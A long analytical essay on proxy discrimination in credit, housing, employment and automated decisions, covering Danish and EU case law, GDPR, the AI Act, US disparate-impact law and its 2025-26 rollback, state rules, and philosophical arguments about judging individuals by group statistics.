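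Critics have objected to this reasoning since a lower court used it in the same case in 2022. Nikolaj Nielsen of the Danish Institute for Human Rights warned in Jyllands-Posten's *Landsret stadfæstede dom i ghetto-sag* (2022) that it could legitimize unequal treatment of ethnic minorities if the authorities put enough of them into one group. Eddie Khawaja, the tenants' lawyer, said after the 2026 ruling that the judges had looked more at the law's wording than at how it worked in practice.

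The critics have the stronger argument on the statistics. Some people of one ethnicity fall on each side of the line, so the category is an inexact proxy, but it is still highly informative about ethnicity because its definition excludes almost everyone of Danish descent. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Slagelse, where the CJEU had said that neither the variety of origins in the category nor the possible presence of people with Western ties ruled out ethnic discrimination. The Supreme Court could still reach its result if it found nothing else in the law's history to suggest an ethnic purpose. Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, said that the Danish courts were taking full advantage of the leeway the CJEU had given them.

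Joachim B. Olsen, a former member of parliament, defends the law in CBS News' *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"* (2026), pointing out that it applies to everyone on a listed estate. The EU Court of Justice had already held in CHEZ and Slagelse that this argument is not sufficient on its own. Olsen added that the number of listed areas fell from 29 in 2018 to five in 2025 and that incomes in these areas had risen. But an area's average income also rises when richer tenants replace poorer ones, so the average can't show whether any individual is better off. Nøjsomhed came off the list in 2021 partly because its population had fallen below 1,000.

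The Mjølnerparken case, about the sale of more than 200 family homes, is still pending before the Eastern High Court. It differs from the Nøjsomhed case because it challenges a plan that the housing law required. The High Court will have to take account of both the Supreme Court's view of the criterion and the CJEU's interpretation of the directive. Anders Svendsen, chief legal adviser of the tenants' union LLO, said the door "may not be completely closed" if tenants can produce the kind of evidence that was missing in the Nøjsomhed case.

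### Applying these cases to a model

These four cases concerned the height of electricity meters, a request for identity papers, a statute and a landlord's rebuilding plan, and none involved an algorithm. The Finnish credit case involved an automated score, but a national tribunal decided it. Any prediction of how the CJEU would treat a model that uses the make-up of an area therefore rests on analogy.

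A lender's model might include the share of residents in each district who have a non-Western background. Under CHEZ, anyone in a penalised district could complain, including a white Danish applicant. If the lender claimed that people in such districts repay less often, it would need evidence rather than common knowledge. CHEZ also covers measures "introduced or maintained" for reasons related to ethnicity. A developer might add the input for an innocent reason and then learn from an audit that it works because it reflects ethnicity. Keeping it for that reason could be direct discrimination.

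An investigator could model the comparison on Slagelse by taking two districts with the same incomes and default rates, one with 45% non-Western residents and the other 55%, and entering the same applicant in each. If the score is lower in the second, its residents fare worse because of who their neighbours are. Deciding on income alone at a later stage wouldn't remove the problem, just as it didn't matter in Slagelse how the landlord chose individual tenants.

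Jyske Finans would help a lender that used only country of birth. Oddly, a crude rule with one input may fall outside the directive, while a model that combines birthplace, language, surname and parents' origin looks more like the Danish criterion. A British lender would gain less from keeping its rule crude. It would also struggle to use the Danish Supreme Court's argument about mixed groups, because section 9 of the Equality Act provides that a racial group can consist of several distinct racial groups.

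In Denmark, by contrast, a lender could now cite the Supreme Court to argue that the non-Western share is neutral. A complainant would then need figures on how the model affected people of particular ethnic origins, which lenders seldom record.

Most models would use something less blatant, such as a district's default rate. A court would then usually have to decide whether this was indirect discrimination and whether the lender could predict default as well from facts about the applicant. It is less clear whether a learning system can discriminate directly when it finds a proxy that no person chose. The CJEU's phrase "reasons relating to ethnic origin" is easier to apply to human decision-makers than to a formula that minimises errors. British law depends less on motive. In the 2009 JFS case, the UK Supreme Court found that a Jewish school's admission rule based on descent was direct race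 discrimination, although the school's motive was religious.

### When a guess counts as sensitive data

Data protection law can prohibit a company's use of data even if no one has proved a disadvantage. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin or religious beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

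The CJEU held in case C-184/20, on 1 August 2022, that the GDPR's special categories of personal data include data from which someone can infer a sensitive trait. Lithuanian law required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. The published declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation. In the Lindenapotheke case of October 2024, the CJEU added that a customer's order for pharmacy medicine is health data even if it is only probable that the medicine is for that customer.

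By this reasoning, a record of who visits a mosque on Fridays contains data on religion, even if one visitor is an electrician who came to do repairs. Likewise, a lender that uses names and addresses to calculate each customer's probable ethnicity is processing data on ethnic origin. An ordinary address is harder to classify. Nearly every address gives some indication of its residents' likely origin, so the broadest reading would bring almost every customer file under Article 9. The CJEU has not decided how strong the link must be.

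The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, decides whether data is sensitive partly by why a company uses it. It does not treat every surname associated with an ethnic group as sensitive, but it does if a company processes surnames because they indicate ethnicity or religion. This test is workable for marketing lists but less helpful for a learning system, which may use the link between surnames and ethnicity or religion without anyone intending it.

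Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025, the court held that a person subject to such a decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits for decisions based on sensitive data.

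### Addresses and income in credit scoring

Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, in the version that came into force in 2018, forbids lenders to calculate a score from address data alone. If they use an address at all, they must tell the person beforehand and keep a record of the notice. They must also be able to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the other data they use are relevant.

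The word "exclusively" makes the ban weak, because a score that gives an address 95% of the weight and age 5% would comply. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU also expressed serious doubts about whether the section is compatible with the GDPR. A 2024 government bill would have replaced the section and banned address data from such scores altogether, but parliament did not pass it before the early election of February 2025.

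The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use data in the GDPR's sensitive categories or data from social networks. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A score like the one in the Finnish case, where the lender never looked at the applicant's income, would not meet this standard.

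When a lender uses automated processing, consumers can ask for human intervention, an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. Article 6 also prohibits credit conditions that discriminate by nationality, place of residence or any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including religion. This narrows the gap in protection for religion, at least for credit.

Article 6 still allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them. The scope of "place of residence" is also unclear. The phrase could cover a refusal based on a postcode, but its more obvious target is a lender that turns away residents of another member state.

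### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment, decisions on public benefits, and pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance. Providers of such systems will have to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They may process sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. A provider can hardly test whether a proxy produces an ethnic disparity without information on ethnicity.

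The data must also suit the geographical setting where the system will be used. A credit model trained in Stockholm, for example, may work badly in rural Finland. This duty is meant to ensure that the model fits its users, and does not allow a lender to judge applicants by their neighbours.

Before they first use a high-risk system, public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers will have to assess how it could affect fundamental rights. People who suffer significant effects from a decision based on such a system will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role.

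These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the revised timetable delays them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, lenders remain subject to the older rules, which apply whether a clerk or a model makes the decision.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Its preamble lists nationality, place of birth and place of residence among the characteristics that cannot justify such a prediction on their own. The ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will occur, so software that sends patrols to a district can remain lawful even if its data come from earlier patrols.

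Section 149 of the Equality Act also requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In the Bridges case of 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant didn't have to prove that the software was biased. A council that bought a fraud model containing postcodes would likewise need to investigate its effects and could not rely only on the supplier's word. Private companies such as motor insurers have no general duty of this kind. Car insurance is also not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems will not cover pricing it by postcode, even after 2027.

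## What United States law forbids

American law also distinguishes between unequal treatment and unequal results, but since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning the rules against unequal results. Whether a lender may use zip codes (US postcodes) now depends partly on the type of loan and the state.

The American terms are disparate treatment, which roughly corresponds to direct discrimination, and disparate impact, which roughly corresponds to indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma for the better jobs at a plant in North Carolina, a state where 34% of white men but only 12% of Black men had finished high school. The courts had not found that the company meant to discriminate, but it lost because it had not shown that a diploma made anyone better at the work.

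Using a proxy can be disparate treatment or disparate impact. A bank manager who rejects applicants from a zip code because its residents are Black commits disparate treatment. If a model uses zip codes because they help predict defaults, and nobody meant to harm Black applicants, those applicants can normally claim only disparate impact.

A company that discovers the harm and keeps the practice anyway is a harder case. In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court considered a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It held that foreseeing the harm to women did not amount to an intent to discriminate. To show intent, the state must have chosen the rule "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it. Feeney was a constitutional case, but courts often use this definition of intent under civil rights statutes too.

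### A true generalisation about women

In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court ruled on the use of an accurate group statistic. The department paid retired men and women equal monthly pensions. Because women live longer on average, their pensions cost more in total, so the department required women to contribute 14.84% more than men with the same salary, which left women with less take-home pay.

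The Court accepted that women live longer than men on average. But many women die younger than the average man, and these women paid extra throughout their careers for years of pension they never received. The Court pointed out that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids discrimination against any "individual". A true generalisation about women therefore did not justify charging an individual woman more.

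The department argued that it was charging for long life rather than for being a woman. The Court answered that many things affect how long people live, but the department had used only sex. It answered the objection that equal contributions would make men subsidise women by saying that insurance always makes better risks pay for worse ones, as when healthy people subsidise the unhealthy. The Court added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race or national origin, and that the law could hardly allow an employer to cut anyone's pay on that basis.

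The ruling does more than reject the ecological fallacy in its broad sense. The department would have lost even if it had presented the higher contribution as a fair estimate of each woman's expected cost, without assuming that every woman would live longer than every man.

Manhart concerned employers who openly use a protected characteristic, not every use of group statistics, and the Court said that it did not mean to transform the insurance industry. Credit law similarly bars credit scoring systems from using race, religion or national origin as a variable. But where someone lives is not a protected characteristic, so a careful borrower whose neighbours default has no general right under federal law to a decision based only on their own record. They can challenge the use of their zip code only if it is connected with something the law protects, such as race.

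### The limits set in Inclusive Communities

In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows claims of disparate impact. The Texas agency distributed tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas charity complained that the agency kept the city segregated by granting too many credits for mostly Black inner-city areas and too few for white suburbs. The Act forbids people to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race, and the majority read those words as referring to consequences as well as motives.

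The Court also made such claims harder to win. A complainant who shows a statistical disparity must also identify a policy and show that it caused the disparity. Defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interest their policy serves. The Court said the law should remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" without pressuring anyone to adopt racial quotas, and that courts should prefer race-neutral remedies. When the case went back to the trial court, the charity lost because it had not proved that a specific policy caused the disparity.

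To test whether a model's use of zip codes causes a disparity, someone could run the model on the same applicants with and without zip codes. If the disparity stays the same, zip codes are not the cause.

The Act also explicitly lets home appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. These can include facts about a place, and the Court gave a neighbourhood's schools as an example. The Court reasoned that this exemption would be unnecessary if the Act covered only intentional discrimination, since an appraiser who considers schools is not acting because of race.

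### The government drops the effects test

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which calls for an end to disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Walsh and Sawchuk, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, but it can change federal agencies' investigations and regulations. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, and the Education Department followed in July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission said it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026).

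The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Since 1977 the main regulation under the Act had recognised an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes that regulation, published a rule on 22 April 2026 that deletes the test and states that the Act does not provide for it. The rule took effect on 21 July. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the agency also closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact.

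The new official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) keeps one form of liability for proxies. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of that characteristic. The word "applied" could cover a lender that starts using zip codes innocently and later keeps using them to exclude an ethnic minority. But after Feeney, a lender that keeps using them for profit, knowing the harm they do, would probably lack the required intention.

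The CFPB declined to say whether statistics alone can prove intent and left that to the courts. Lenders also asked it to confirm that they may still estimate their customers' ethnicity, for instance from surnames and addresses, to check their own decisions. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, says the agency signalled that they may. That is a generous reading, since the CFPB replied that the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation, and it made no change in response.

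The rule also affects which places lenders serve. The old regulation prohibited acts and practices that would discourage people, on a prohibited ground, from applying. The new one covers only statements and images, so a bank's decision about where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the old protection had prevented lenders from keeping branches and marketing out of Black communities. Choosing locations to avoid Black customers may still break other civil rights laws.

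### The lawsuits in Washington and Massachusetts

Two federal lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies that test credit models for bias sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. The central question in both is whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself allows claims of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

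The Act forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other grounds, and the CFPB argues that these words refer to the lender's reasons. The statutes under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in employment law, but the Act has no such phrase. In Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), an age discrimination case, the justices agreed that a plain ban on discriminating "because of" age did not cover disparate impact, although a plurality found that a neighbouring clause about effects did.

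The plaintiffs in Washington reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in Griggs when it condemned barriers that nobody had intended to be discriminatory, and that Congress modelled the credit statute on that approach. This shows that the phrase is compatible with an effects test, but not that it requires one. Their evidence of Congress's intent is stronger. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited Griggs as a guide, and Congress later rejected two attempts to limit the Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB answers that a committee report is not law and that the text matters more.

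The Fair Housing Act is harder for the CFPB to explain, because its section on housing loans also lacks any phrase about effects, yet Inclusive Communities held that the section covers disparate impact. The CFPB attributes this partly to the section's exemption for appraisers, which has no counterpart in the credit statute. But it concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it passed the original section.

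The CFPB says that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when designing policies and to balance outcomes between groups, and that this may violate the Constitution. Opponents of the rule told the agency that it had given no examples of this, and that approving one person's loan does not take credit from another.

Opponents also said that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that intentional proxies remain unlawful, and that disparate-impact liability could burden developers whose models might extend credit to more people. But the ban on intentional proxies does not help when a learning system finds a proxy that nobody chose. The CFPB accepts that some neutral policies with unequal effects will go unpunished and says Congress chose this.

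The plaintiffs also make procedural complaints, saying that the CFPB gave the public too little time to comment and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The National Law Review's *NFHA Amends Challenge to CFPB’s Regulation B Rule* reports that in August the Washington plaintiffs added a claim that the CFPB had failed to consult other regulators. A court that accepted one of these complaints could strike down the rule without deciding what the statute means. *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (Perera, 2026) reports that in November the CFPB told the Washington court that the challenge was largely a disagreement about policy.

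The Washington plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule, so it remains in force while the case continues. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. Legal commentators on Mondaq expect the trial and appeal courts in Washington to accept disparate impact if they reach the question, but think the Supreme Court may well reject it.

### Housing keeps its effects test for now

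The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had a rule on disparate impact since 2013. Under the current version, a complainant must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest. Even then, the complainant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest.

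HUD proposed on 14 January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rule and leave the standards to the courts, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains. It had apparently not issued a final version by November, so the existing rule still stands. A final repeal would not end disparate-impact claims over housing, because the *Inclusive Communities* decision interprets the Fair Housing Act rather than HUD's regulations. But HUD now prioritizes intentional discrimination, so more of these cases will depend on private plaintiffs.

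### Illinois and zip codes

Many states still apply their own effects tests. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, or "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes" (LegiScan, *Limit Predictive Analytics Use*, 2024). The ban covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal and other employment decisions. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these purposes.

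The law doesn't define when a zip code is a proxy. On the narrowest reading, it is a proxy only if an employer uses it in order to sort people by race or another protected characteristic. On the broadest reading, it is a proxy wherever zip codes correlate with ethnicity, as they do in most segregated cities, and any use of it there is unlawful. That would bar a hospital in such a city from using zip codes to find on-call nurses who live within 20 minutes of its emergency department.

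Under a middle reading, a zip code would count as a proxy if it is useful because of its link with the protected class. Suppose a shop's hiring model gives lower scores to applicants from certain zip codes because people hired from them have tended to leave sooner. If the zip codes stop predicting departures once an analyst adds ethnicity to the model, they were standing in for ethnicity or something correlated with it. If long commutes explain the departures, the zip codes were standing in for distance. The wording gives this reading some support. The clause on AI already covers discriminatory effects, so the words about zip codes would add little if they required only an effect, at least for employers that use AI.

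The Illinois Department of Human Rights is responsible for writing the implementing rules. A draft from late 2025 dealt mainly with when and how employers must tell people about AI, which leaves the meaning of "as a proxy" to later rules or the courts. The ban also names only zip codes, so an employer could avoid it by switching to census tracts. The clause on AI would still apply if the census tracts had the same effect.

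### Colorado, California and New Jersey

A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of outside data about customers, such as their location. An insurer breaks the law if the data correlate with a characteristic such as race, national origin or religion, and their use harms that group more than their link to insurance losses and costs can justify. An insurer could therefore still charge more in a zip code with many car thefts. In 2025 the state extended its detailed rules on checking models for such discrimination from life insurers to car and health insurers.

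California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. This definition doesn't mention intent, so it is easier to meet than the CFPB's. The state's employment rules also define national origin to include cultural or linguistic characteristics associated with a national origin group, and names associated with one. Penalising an applicant's name could therefore be national origin discrimination, even without proof of where the applicant's family came from.

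New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. They cover employment, housing and lending, including decisions made with automated tools. A company must justify a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, and may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would work as well.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a lender offers personal loans and receives 10,000 applications, 2,000 of them from members of an ethnic minority. Its model uses zip codes, which carry information about ethnicity. The developers included them to predict defaults and had no wish to harm anyone. An analyst compares this model with two others that each approve the same total of 6,600 loans:

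| Model | Minority applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zip codes | 50% | 70% | 6% |
| Without zip codes | 60% | 67.5% | 6.5% |
| With bank account data instead | 62% | 67% | 6% |

Under the old credit rule, the lender would probably lose. Removing zip codes shrinks the gap in approvals from 20 percentage points to 7.5, so zip codes cause most of the gap. The lender can show a business need for them, since it would have 33 more defaults without them. But under the old commentary, that defence failed if less discriminatory means could reasonably meet the need equally well, as the third model does. If that model didn't exist, the lender would have a good defence despite the 20-point gap.

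Under the new rule, the same figures don't establish a violation. Zip codes are neutral on their face, and nobody designed or applied them with the intention of disadvantaging the minority. The commentary says that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment. A rejected applicant would need other evidence, such as an email in which a manager asked for zip codes in order to keep the minority out.

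The applicant could still sue and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. The lender might therefore avoid liability for loans it refused while the rule was in force.

Under a state effects test such as New Jersey's, the third model would again count heavily against the lender. New York's financial regulator has also reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The center represents the plaintiffs in Massachusetts.

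If the loans were mortgages, the applicant could also bring a disparate-impact claim under the federal Fair Housing Act in any state. Comparing the first two models would help the applicant prove causation, which Inclusive Communities requires. The lender could comply by adopting the third model, without considering anyone's race in its decisions.

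## Whether an accurate group statistic can still wrong a person

In Manhart, a statute protected individual women from a true generalisation, but a moral complaint needs a basis other than a statute. To see whether there is one, suppose that a group statistic is true, that the decision-maker weighs it correctly, and that using it improves decisions on average, as it does for the unprejudiced employer in Phelps's model.

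For example, suppose an adviser program has the statistic that 90% of the people in a user's district are observant members of one religion. To make the statistic as useful as possible, suppose also that all of them want religious advice on family matters and nobody else does. A woman in the district who stopped believing years ago asks the program how to tell her husband she wants to separate. Apart from her question, the program has only the district statistic to go on. Without asking whether she is religious, it explains the religion's teaching on marriage and suggests that she speak to a clergyman first.

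If 1,000 residents ask such questions, the program serves 900 of them well and misjudges 100. It has made no statistical mistake, so her complaint must have another basis.

### The right to be treated as an individual

She might say that the program failed to treat her as an individual. Her complaint assumes that people have a right to be treated as individuals, and that judging someone by a statistic about their group violates that right. If both assumptions are true, the program wronged her even though the 90% figure is accurate.

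The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer objects that every judgement about a person relies on generalisations. His draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) discusses Betty Smith, who was driving in Massachusetts one night in 1941 when a bus forced her car off the road. Only one company was licensed to run buses on that route. Smith had to show only that the bus more likely than not belonged to that company, but the court kept her case from the jury because she had no direct evidence that it did. Schauer points out that the court would almost certainly have let a jury hear her if she had claimed to have glimpsed the company's name through fog without her glasses. Such a glimpse could easily be less reliable than the evidence about the route.

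Direct evidence also depends on generalisation. A blind passenger who recognises a bus by its sound relies on most such sounds having come from buses, and Schauer argues that sight works in the same way. Likewise, if the woman had written that she no longer goes to services, the program would have to rely on the generalisation that most people who write this don't want religious advice. Her own words would be better evidence than her address, but the difference is one of degree.

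Judging a stranger by the group they appear to belong to is sometimes harmless. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a lost child who asks someone in a shop uniform for help, which wrongs nobody.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen interprets the right in a way that people could respect. In the definition that Beeghly quotes, you treat someone as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or not, informs how you treat them. On this reading, the right requires the program to use the 90%. The woman's complaint is that the program left out her answer to a question it could have asked in one sentence. She would have no such complaint about a printed leaflet sent to every household, because a leaflet has no way to collect her answer.

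This definition makes the right workable but doesn't explain why anyone has it. Beeghly points out that someone who judges a cup in her cupboard without using all the available information fails, by this definition, to treat the cup as an individual, yet she has done nothing wrong. The definition also excuses some people it shouldn't. Beeghly imagines a man, raised in a closed sect, who passes gay rights protesters on a bus and thinks of them as degenerates. He may have used all the information reasonably available to him, in which case he would count as treating them as individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think that failing to treat people as individuals is inherently wrong, and explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does.

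### A birthplace and a repayment record

Respect for autonomy might supply the missing reason. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) argued that treating people as individuals requires respecting a morally important property they have, not avoiding generalisations. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he identifies that property as autonomy. People are individuals in the sense that matters because they can make their own choices and, through them, partly shape their characters and lives. Respecting something means regarding it in a way consistent with its value, so anyone who judges a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how that person has used their autonomy.

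Eidelson compares ignoring this evidence to judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials. He adds that anyone predicting people's choices must allow that they could choose differently.

Suppose a man has paid 24 instalments on time, which is at least partly his own doing, unlike his birthplace. If a lender refuses him because people born in the same place often default, it treats his choices as though they didn't count. On Eidelson's account, the lender may still use his birthplace if it also gives his payment record reasonable weight. If he has no record and the lender can't reasonably learn more about him, relying on birthplace alone need not be disrespectful in this way, though it may be illegal or wrong for another reason.

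Eidelson also argues that taking a person's origin into account can be the respectful course. A two-year credit history looks suspiciously short for a man of forty until the lender learns that he moved to the country two years ago. Using information about an individual can also be disrespectful if the decision-maker relies on one fact and ignores others that matter. Eidelson's example is an employer who rejects an applicant for an old conviction despite obvious evidence that he has reformed.

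The difficulty is what "reasonable weight" means. If it means the weight that gives the most accurate estimate, Eidelson's account seldom requires more than good statistics would. In the earlier partial pooling example, that weight was only 9% for one repaid loan. If respect requires more than that, the lender has to make more mistakes, and the condition doesn't settle how many. Eidelson's account does differ from Lippert-Rasmussen's in what a decision-maker may ignore. If owners of a certain phone were slightly less observant, a program that disregarded the phone would fail Lippert-Rasmussen's test but not Eidelson's.

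Leaving a religion is the kind of choice Eidelson has in mind. If the woman had mentioned it, the program would clearly have failed to respect her. She hadn't, so whether it failed to respect her again depends on whether the answer was reasonably available to a program that never asked. The 90% figure is consistent with her choosing differently, but a program that kept returning to religion after she had declined would not leave her room to do so.

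Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, object that autonomy is too broad an idea to explain individuality, because locking someone up disregards their autonomy but not obviously their individuality. They propose treating people as agents, and sometimes as members of groups that act together. A district doesn't act, so we can't infer what the woman intends from the fact that she lives in one. But if she were the secretary of a parish council, which does act, and asked how to announce its decision, an answer about her private beliefs would miss the point.

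### Harm, fairness and social meaning

A simpler explanation is that some decisions based on group statistics are bad because they cause avoidable harm. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* defends this view for automated systems that disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input.

Suppose that religious advice is worth 1 point to a user who wants it and does 5 points of damage to one who doesn't, perhaps because she gives up looking for help. If 900 of 1,000 users want the advice and the program assumes they all do, the total is 900 − 500 = 400 points. If it asked everyone first, and the trouble of answering took 0.1 points from each user, the total would be 900 − 100 = 800. So the assumption does more good than harm overall, but the other 100 can object that the program could easily have spared them. If unwanted advice did only half a point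 of damage, assuming would produce 850 points, and it would be better not to ask.

Computer scientists have often looked for the wrong instead in inequalities between groups, such as differences in their share of positive decisions, the accuracy of those decisions or the mix of errors. Thomsen argues that none of these inequalities is bad in itself. Suppose a hospital's program diagnoses tumours perfectly and finds that they are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients. The hospital could equalise these rates only by giving some patients wrong diagnoses.

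In another of Thomsen's cases, the program is right about 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve the lower figure. Making the accuracy equal would mean 40 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 majority patients, with no benefit to anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down. The adviser program is right about every observant user and wrong about everyone else, so making it wrong about everybody would also make its accuracy equal.

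Some egalitarians accept that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect, because it is more equal. Thomsen answers that they care about how well people's whole lives go, and that equal error rates often have little to do with this. Comparing error rates is still useful as a warning. If developers could have made the program more accurate for the minority without making it worse for anyone else, Thomsen counts the extra mistakes as harm.

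Wilfried Hinsch still defends a fairness standard, on which a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for different demographic groups. He adds that justice also requires the burdens on individuals to be proportionate. Thomsen's objection applies to equal reliability too, because a developer could achieve it by making predictions worse for one group. The proportionality requirement is closer to the woman's complaint, because she could make that complaint even if the program treated every group alike. It also fits an example in Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference*, in which employers hesitate to promote an ambitious young woman because more women than men leave careers like hers for family reasons.

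The harm account has trouble with cases where someone has to lose. If a university has 100 places, a different ranking changes who misses out but not how many do. Thomsen replies that the same refusal hurts some people more than others, and that a visible pattern of refusals can bring stigma, mistrust and further discrimination on a whole group. This reply covers many real cases, but it would not apply if the groups were equally vulnerable and nobody noticed the pattern.

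Stigma depends on what people take a decision to mean. Eidelson gives the example of a man who spits in a woman's direction, knowing how she will understand it. Spitting is an insult only by convention, but someone who valued her would count her hurt as a reason not to do it. Similarly, if many people in the country look down on the religion, users may take unrequested religious advice as a sign that the program's makers look down on them too, even though the 90% figure is accurate. Eidelson adds that where the wrong depends on convention, it may be better to change what a practice means than to abandon it. For example, the program could offer everyone both religious and secular advice.

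Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, applied Eidelson's wider theory of discrimination to algorithms and found that secret discrimination may be morally neutral in a limited range of cases. Sahlgren calls this conclusion striking and argues for transparency on other grounds, such as trust and accountability.

### When good evidence may not be enough

Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong a person before anyone acts on it. They often discuss the historian John Hope Franklin, whom a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington mistook for a member of staff. Franklin was the club's first Black member, and almost all of its staff were Black, so she had good statistical evidence for her belief.

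Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, defends moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations help determine whether a belief is justified. One of her arguments is that because evidence almost never rules out error, how much evidence is enough depends on how bad an error would be, which is partly a moral question. She takes this idea from Richard Rudner, who noted in 1953 that scientists should demand more evidence that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe than that a belt-buckle stamping machine works. In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Basu applies the idea to racist beliefs, which carry the added risk of wronging the people they are about.

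One way to put numbers on this is to let $G$ be the gain from a correct assumption and $L$ the loss from a wrong one, with secular advice counting as zero. If the program can't ask, religious advice is worth giving only when the probability $p$ that the user wants it satisfies

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

If a correct assumption gains 1 and a wrong one loses 5, the assumption must be right more than 83% of the time to be worth making, so a statistic that holds for 90% of a group is enough. If a wrong assumption loses 20, the threshold rises to 95%, and 90% is too low. The same statistic could therefore justify an assumption about a recipe but not one about a marriage.

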